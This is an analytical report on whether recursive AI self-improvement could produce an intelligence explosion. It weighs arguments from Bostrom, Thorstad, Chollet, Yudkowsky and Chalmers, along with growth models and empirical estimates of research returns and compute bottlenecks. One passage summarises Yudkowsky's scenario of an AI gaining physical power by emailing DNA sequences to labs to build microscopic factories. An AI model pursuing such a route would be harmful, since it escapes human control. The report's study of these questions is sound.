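Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models an AI's rate of improvement as the optimisation power applied to it (the amount and quality of design effort) divided by its recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). If effort doubles whenever the AI's intelligence doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom derives faster growth from the history of computing. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, going from two units to four takes as much work as going from one to two, so each unit takes half as much work as before. Recalcitrance therefore falls in inverse proportion to the system's capacity. If the system also supplies the effort, effort rises as recalcitrance falls,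 and both changes speed up growth. Thorstad reports that intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad rejects both parts of this reading of history. The effort wasn't constant, since economists estimate that doubling chip capacity took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also doesn't accept that intelligence grew in step with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

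Here too, the answer depends on the scale. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose only 18-fold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000, and Bostrom's assumption is roughly right for transistors. But if intelligence rises by the same amount with each doubling of hardware, the last increase took 18 times as much effort as the first, and Thorstad is right.

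Thorstad supports the second view with a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. But they measured strength in chess and Go by Elo rating. Each additional Elo point multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. None of the survey's scales measures how much better a model becomes at AI research, which is what the premise depends on.

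Thorstad's more general objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish are caught first and the shrewd ones remain. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the remaining ideas and not in who is looking for them. But better or more numerous researchers can find more ideas even as the difficulty rises, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for explosive growth already allow for ideas getting harder to find. His objection defeats their conclusion only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

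### Nothing stops the process early

A loop with a strong enough gain could still fail because it lacks something it needs or because someone switches it off. Chollet argues that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a computer program's work can be made faster and the rest can't, the program can run at most ten times as fast. He also argues that chips are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars.

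Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round an obstacle. When Fermi's team pushed a neutron-absorbing rod into their pile, the uranium didn't push it back out, but an AI might rent more computers or find a method that needs fewer experiments. It would also prefer the fastest returns. An investment that grows a hundredfold in a year is worse than one that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour with the gains reinvested, which grows more than 6,000-fold. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to work on its own code long before it builds chip factories. He admits that improvements to the code will hit a ceiling, so his scenario needs that ceiling to be well above the level at which the AI can solve hard problems in the physical world.

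Chollet also says that self-improving systems in practice show linear or S-shaped progress, not exponential growth. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time without being stopped by a shortage of inputs such as wheat. That is a fair answer to Chollet, but growth of a few per cent a year is too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. He doesn't test that explanation in his reply, and progress would also look linear if discoveries became harder to make as the easy ones were used up.

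Physical limits guarantee that growth will end somewhere, but that is little reason to expect it to end near the human level. Yudkowsky compares the argument from limits to saying that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite. Bottlenecks in chips or experiments are a more serious problem because they can take effect early, but they may only slow the process. If everything else sped up without limit, the program in Thorstad's arithmetic would still run ten times as fast.

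Chalmers thinks that if the process stops, the most likely reason is that someone chose to stop it. People might ban further development, or an advanced AI might decline to build its successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it saw that a successor was not in its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, they thought their government wouldn't prevent such research, for fear that another country would get there first. This part of the premise depends on what governments, companies and perhaps AIs decide, so measuring the technology can't confirm it.

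### The conclusion: far beyond the human level, and soon

Even if all four premises hold, they establish an explosion only in the ability to design AI. The conclusion is about abilities in general, so it also depends on a link between that ability and others. Chalmers calls the absence of such a link a correlation obstacle. For example, an AI might become far better at programming without becoming much better at science or at making peace. He suspects that enough abilities would improve together to make the result interesting, partly because an AI that excels at design could build other systems with the missing abilities.

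Chollet doubts that greater intelligence brings proportionally greater power. If it did, he argues, people with exceptionally high IQs would be solving problems that nobody else could and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so the range of human ability sets no limit for machines. Someone who took the cleverest chimpanzees as the limit would conclude that humans can't reach the Moon. Even so, a superhuman AI might not quickly gain power over the physical world, and Yudkowsky's scenario for how it could relies on several guesses. In 2013 he imagined an AI that learned to predict the structure of proteins, emailed DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and used the results to build microscopic factories. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction for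 single proteins, but it could do little else, and no such factories followed.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that a sustained period of accelerating growth in intelligence would be so unusual that we should expect one only on very strong evidence, and he finds the evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom far too weak. Yudkowsky had already questioned this way of setting the starting odds. Ray Kurzweil compares the arrival of advanced AI to the steady improvement of chips, Hanson to the start of farming, and one online critic to prophecies of a new world, which have all failed so far. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't agree on what it resembles, the comparisons are probably too distant to settle the question. His argument weakens Thorstad's presumption against an explosion, but it isn't evidence for one.

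Thorstad also shows how much the argument depends on the word "soon". If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In Bostrom's model it takes less than 18 months. AI would end up far beyond the human level in all three cases, but only the last would count as fooming.

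## The growth condition: when improvement speeds itself up

The most disputed premise of the argument is that each gain is large enough to yield the next. Economists have expressed this premise as an equation, and many start from one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research adds to technology in general. When they apply it to AI, the outcome depends on two numbers: how much more a larger research force gets done, and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

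### Jones's equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. If A rises from 1 to 10, a developer needs only a tenth of the original compute to train an equally able model. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is research labour, roughly the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.

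The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected less than that, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The number β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

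growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once A has quadrupled. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate that would triple it every year if it lasted. With a fixed number of researchers, A would reach 42 after ten years, compared with 59,000 if it had kept tripling.

To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. If efficiency has been growing steadily, dividing its historical growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of the ratio. In Jones's account of the wider economy, the extra researchers came from a growing population.

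### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the compute that a company uses to run its AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, each copy of the AI needs half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour is then compute times efficiency, L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

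because exponents add when powers of the same number are multiplied. If the company's compute stays fixed, A is the only quantity on the right that changes. Dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling A now doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also multiplies the difficulty of the work by 2^β. If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds itself up. If λ/β is below 1, growth slows down.

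In this model, λ/β is also the loop gain. Making the research force permanently 1 per cent larger would eventually raise efficiency about λ/β per cent above what it would otherwise have been. Since L = C·A, the research force would then grow by the same percentage, which starts the next round.

The literature uses r for two different quantities. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for λ/β in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Houlden also use it for the returns to software research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Toby Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. If β is 0.5, an r of 1.5 in Eth and Davidson's sense means an exponent of 1.25, while an r of 1.5 in Ord's sense means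 a λ/β of 2. Confusing the two in this example would change the predicted time until a singularity by a factor of two. This report uses r to mean λ/β from here on.

### Three cases

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the equation exactly for exponents above 1. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was surprised that merely raising the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. Any exponent above 1 does so, though the date may be far off. If A starts at 1 and its growth rate starts at g, A becomes infinite after 1/((λ−β)·g) years.

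In the cases below, β is 0.5, the starting growth rate is ln 3 (about 1.1), and only λ varies. A would triple in a year if it kept growing at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rate, which comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in the main stage of training.

| Who does the research | r = λ/β | Years until A is 1,000 | Years until A is 1,000,000 | Years until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
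| A fixed number of people | none (no loop) | 56 | 1,819 | never |
| AI, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 27 | never |
| AI, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 6.3 | 12.6 | never |
| AI, λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| AI, λ = 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

At λ = 0.4, growth slows. After nine years, A is growing by about 73 per cent a year instead of tripling. By then, A has still risen nearly a thousandfold, an increase that would take a fixed number of people 56 years.

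At λ = 0.6, A rises about a thousandfold in the first four and a half years, and its growth rate doubles. The next thousandfold rise takes 2.3 years and the one after that about 1.1, and so on until A becomes infinite in the equation after 9.1 years. At λ = 1, A becomes infinite after 1.8 years, but it reaches very large values only near the end. It is about 480 a month before that point and 440,000 a day before it.

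The columns for thousandfold and millionfold gains are more useful than the dates when the curve reaches infinity, because real efficiency must stop following the curve at some point. A gain close to a thousandfold has already happened. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Nobody knows whether a millionfold gain is possible. If efficiency can rise only a thousandfold, the main difference between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 is that the rise takes nine years at 0.4 and four and a half at 0.6.

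These cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. After one year, A is 2.8 at λ = 0.4, 3.0 at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 at λ = 0.6. Published estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on what they count, so measurement error could easily hide the difference. The timing of the singularity also depends heavily on the starting rate. At λ = 0.6, starting with tenfold yearly growth brings it forward to 4.3 years, and starting with 1.5-fold growth delays it to 25 years.

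If λ were 0.51, r would be 1.02 and A would reach infinity only after 91 years. After ten years A would be about 113,000, compared with 59,000 if it had tripled every year. Progress would be speeding itself up, but for most of a decade nobody would notice much difference, so how far the process gets past the threshold matters more than passing it.

λ is uncertain because Jones's reasons for keeping it at or below 1 are based on human researchers, who communicate slowly. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that a machine's parts could share everything they knew in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. If he was right, λ could exceed 1 for AI. But copies of one model might all have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which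 would push λ down. The history of human research can't settle what λ would be for AI.

### An explosion of efficiency, not of intelligence

Efficiency grows without limit in these equations, and so the number of AI researchers at work does too, but the researchers never become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that brought greater gains. He still thinks the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion is an important gap.

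Economists have good reason to model efficiency rather than intelligence, because efficiency can be measured by the compute needed for a given result, while intelligence has no natural unit. They then don't have to decide whether one system is twice as intelligent as another. But their models cannot show whether a very large number of equally able researchers would solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Ord points out that even with unlimited compute, an AI might remain weak wherever there is no clean way to score its answers, since much recent progress came from training on problems that a program can mark.

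The choice of scale was a serious problem for the proportionality thesis, but it matters less for whether a quantity becomes infinite. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, so a researcher can look for a finite-time singularity in either. However, whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on which one the researcher uses.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100 per cent. He warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete, has a similar property. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still be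 slow to learn or poor at original work.

### More than one loop

In Jones's equation, improvement feeds back only through the size of the research force and the difficulty of the next idea. Real AI research has more such links, and Cunningham and colleagues describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to labour is λ, and its elasticity with respect to A is 1−β.

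Their rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from A back to dA/dt, and then add the products. Progress in algorithms speeds itself up if the total is above 1. In the simple model, the direct loop contributes 1−β. The loop through the research force contributes 1 × λ, because 1 per cent more efficiency gives 1 per cent more labour. The total is 1+λ−β, which is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1.

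The rule becomes useful when a loop has several links. In the earlier invented example, links of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 multiplied to a loop gain of 0.9. If the 1.2 is a return to research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the loop through the AI contributes 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the direct loop adds 0.5. The total is 0.95, which is below 1, as is the loop gain.

Unlike λ and β in the worked cases, these elasticities can change, which is why a growth spurt can end. In the earlier example, AI could improve only one of two parts of training that started out equally expensive. At first, a 1 per cent gain in that part's efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once the improved part costs a ninth as much as the other, the same gain adds only about 0.1 per cent. Because this link is now a fifth as strong, the total may drop below 1 even though the AI is better than ever at the part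 it can improve.

The simple sum is also not enough when several quantities build up at once. The equation L = C·A treats the efficiency of training a model and the efficiency of running it as one quantity, but they are different. Cunningham and colleagues also work out a version that separates them. Suppose the total elasticity of each kind of progress is 0.7 with respect to its own efficiency and 0.4 with respect to the other's. Neither could keep accelerating alone, since each falls 0.3 short of 1. Together they can, because the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) is larger than the product of the two shortfalls (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). A company that measured only one kind of efficiency could wrongly conclude that its loop was too weak to keep accelerating. Loops that run through revenue and chip purchases can add to the total in a similar way.

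### Improvement in rounds

All of these equations treat AI's research ability as improving continuously, but in practice it improves in rounds. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but a round of AI improvement can last months.

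The difference is large when λ = 1. Suppose the AI researchers get an improved version of themselves only once every three months, so that each quarter's progress depends on the value of A at the start of that quarter. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after 1.8 years. With quarterly rounds, A is only 27 after two years, about 10,000 after three, and more than six quadrillion after four, but it is always finite.

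Ord shows that this holds for any fixed generation time, however steeply the gains grow. Only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. In the quarterly example, A multiplies by about 80,000 from 3.75 to 4 years, an average doubling time of less than six days. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months.

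In the continuous equations, growth is rarely faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Moravec found one exception, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), which gives a double exponential. Ord suggests this could arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each becomes slightly more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Squaring the logarithmic factor brings back the singularity, where A becomes infinite in finite time. When Ord includes rounds of fixed length, a strong loop usually produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

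### What a singularity would need

A value can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date, so the rounds have to get shorter, and quickly enough that their total length is finite. Rounds that each take half as long as the one before, like the doublings of a hyperbola, meet this condition. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows very slowly (a million rounds take about 14 years) but without limit, so it eventually passes any date.

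Ord's Singularity Theorem combines this with a condition on the gains. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity. Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many steps. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A has passed every finite value by then. If either condition fails, A is still finite at every date.

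The gains can be small. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then a half, then a third, and so on. Ord uses two extreme cases to show that a small difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can outweigh an enormous difference in how much each round increases A. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows enormously but there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity.

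Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model to show how each round of improvement can take less time than the last. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. By the end of the fourth year there have been infinitely many doublings.

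In his own, more cautious calculation, Solomonoff assumed that society would keep buying more machines and that the cost of computing halved every four years, then every two once there was as much artificial research labour as human. He calculated that the research community would become infinitely large after 4.6 years if society spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, as much AI labour as all human computer scientists provided. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. He commented that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He did not expect an infinite research community, but he thought that one at least 100 times as large was very likely within the 11 years.

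Neither version allows for ideas getting harder to find, and chip research has needed more and more people. On the figures from Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom, research effort on chips doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. If transistor counts are a fair measure of progress, λ/β is about 5, far above 1, so the growing research effort is a smaller problem for the model than it looks. The generation time is a more serious obstacle, because faster thinking doesn't let a company build a chip factory in half the time, then a quarter, then an eighth.

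In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) approached the same question by modeling the growth of knowledge. His first model assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. This produces a singularity, but he thought the first assumption too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each one grow in proportion to knowledge, the singularity returns.

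*Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999), a mailing-list post, quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. Finney expected diminishing returns, and friction in coordinating ever more computers and people. In Jones's equation, these objections correspond to β and λ. Whether they defeat Moravec's model depends on the size of the two numbers.

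According to Ord, Moravec also asked how much faster each generation of machines has to be for infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the nth round takes 1/n² as long, and infinitely many rounds take only about 1.6 times as long as the first.

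### When rounds can't get any shorter

Shorter training runs could shorten each round of improvement somewhat. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers might keep shortening them and progress might keep accelerating. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects the generation time to reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but those are a tiny part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains from rewriting them would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same.

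A floor on the length of each round would give an intelligence explosion several phases. Suppose that each round improves A by 10 per cent and takes 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from six months. Without a floor, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. If no round can take less than a week, the rounds reach that floor after about 4.8 years, when A has grown only 19-fold. A then grows exponentially at 10 per cent a week, or about 140-fold a year. Ord expects such a phase to last until A approaches some upper limit and the curve flattens. A never becomes infinite, but its growth in the weekly phase would be fast enough to count as fooming.

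The growth rate alone could easily mislead observers. Ord notes that if some measure of AI ability rose by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any exponential but finite at every date, whereas the usual equation would suggest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. To find out whether the process could go further, an observer would need to know how long each round of improvement takes and how much shorter it could become. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report these generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage of training on problems that a program can mark.

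## What could slow the loop

The simplest growth equations leave out several obstacles, including a minimum length for each round. Chan and colleagues list four: ideas that get harder to find, limited compute and data, tasks that AI can't do, and work that takes a long time however many researchers there are. Any of them could keep the loop gain below 1, or end a runaway process that had already begun.

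### Ideas that get harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Thorstad uses their figure of an 18-fold rise in research effort on chips to argue against Bostrom. Rising difficulty stops an AI loop only if r, the return to research, is below 1.

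*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r in two ways. The first uses the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort and compares its growth with existing estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had improved. For computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is about 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.2, and the estimate for computer vision is about 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1.

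Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since late 2022. Compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. They guess that compute takes two-thirds of the research budget, so research effort as a weighted average doubled about 1.7 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, which gives an r just below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, get exactly 1. The estimate of r for language models therefore depends on whether one measures research effort by papers or by chips and staff.

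Both ways of counting research effort miss a lot. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. OpenAI's researchers also learn from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including universities would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. Progress is hard to measure too, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume it was constant. Computer chess has better data, since ratings show how much programs improved each year. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.83 for computer chess.

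Even with better data, we would still have to extrapolate. Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort a thousandfold within a few years. I therefore treat the estimates as evidence that r is probably near 1, but not as evidence of whether it would be above or below 1 after full automation.

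### Experiments that need chips

If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute to test ideas with. They might make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully, or they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, which measures how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff and the company responds by using 2 per cent more chips per employee, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, one input can largely replace the other. Below 1, each increasingly limits how much the other can contribute, and at zero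 they only work in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, the usual condition on r still applies if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as research continued. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

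Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, and researchers may learn little about a huge model from testing a tiny one. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to full size, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

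The data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. In one check, Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

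Small experiments would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at using them to predict large results. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. That gain comes only once, however, and the number of tests still shrinks as the largest models grow. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve predictions from small experiments, but they have no data on by how much.

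Ho and Whitfill's baseline is an elasticity of exactly 1, which is between the two estimates. At that elasticity, with compute at two-thirds of the research budget, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises research effort by only 26 per cent. The same assumptions divide every estimate of r by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

A compute bottleneck could still leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, or a year's progress in 12 days. A commenter objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has already varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found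 this persuasive evidence that the bottleneck is looser than his formula implied. He thought the evidence was weaker if the scarce input is near-full-size experiments, the same uncertainty that separates Whitfill and Wu's two results.

### Gains that need large training runs

Some algorithms save a lot of compute only in large training runs. If most progress comes from such algorithms, a company that improved its algorithms without adding chips would gain much less than past trends suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They measured how much more compute a model needed to reach the same accuracy without each invention. Most inventions saved less than half the compute.

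The large exception was the Transformer, a 2017 network design that replaced the older LSTM. A modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth at a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's notable models. Better balancing model size against the amount of training data also helps more at large scale. Together, these two changes account for roughly a 1,300-fold gain out of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

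This also affects r. Cunningham and colleagues report implied rates of progress in the main stage of training of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Using these rates in Ho and Whitfill's second method would lower r from just below 1 to about 0.8 and 0.35, respectively. The rates leave out later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened, so the true figures are probably higher.

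Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence that the advantage grows with scale within the range they tested, but their largest model had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a very long way to reach the scale of leading systems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier statistical analysis, found that changes whose advantage grows with scale had contributed very little. It relied on published results from many different models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one invention. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports Gundlach and colleagues on a related point, reporting that the inventions that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

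Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worry with an extreme model, in which an AI's ability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect unless compute also increases.

The best reply, also from Ho and Whitfill, is that companies may have found methods that work at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs and had little reason to look for anything else. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have a different goal, and might find better ways to use small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody has tested this properly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover, which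 would be a fairly direct test.

### Data

Besides the shortage of internet text, people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Developers partly avoid both problems by training models on tasks that a program can grade. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research suits this method well, because an AI can change training code, run it, and quickly see whether training got faster. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

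Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, a model of self-improvement that considers only researchers and chips leaves out the main source of that progress. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage matters less.

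Even if Millidge is right, the loop wouldn't necessarily stop. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering bad text out of the training data probably gives a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce the problems and practice environments for later training. I find the second point more convincing for programming than for subjects where a program can't check the answer.

### Tasks that AI can't do

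Adding AI researchers helps less and less if people still have to do an essential part of the work. Jones's equation leaves out this limit because it treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks and assumes that AI can do a certain share of them.

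The share of research tasks that AI can do limits how much it can raise research output. On his central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, unlimited AI labour would raise output about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

In Tadepalli's model, acceleration therefore sustains itself only if AI both takes over the remaining tasks quickly, which he calls capability, and gets more research done per unit of inference compute, which he calls efficiency. Without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. The returns to research on capability and on efficiency must each be above 1.

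He estimates the efficiency return in much the same way as r. The research done per unit of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four widely differing estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running models anyone can download, at a fixed score on a science test and after removing the effect of better chips. Using only the lowest estimate, which comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work, would give a return of about 0.1, and using only the highest would give about 1.4.

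For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He converts task length into a share of research work using the times that people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. If research work is distributed across task lengths in the same way, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

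Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. The 95 per cent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. The median capability return is only 2.01, because the ranges for two important inputs extend further below his central values than above them. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than all the other inputs together.

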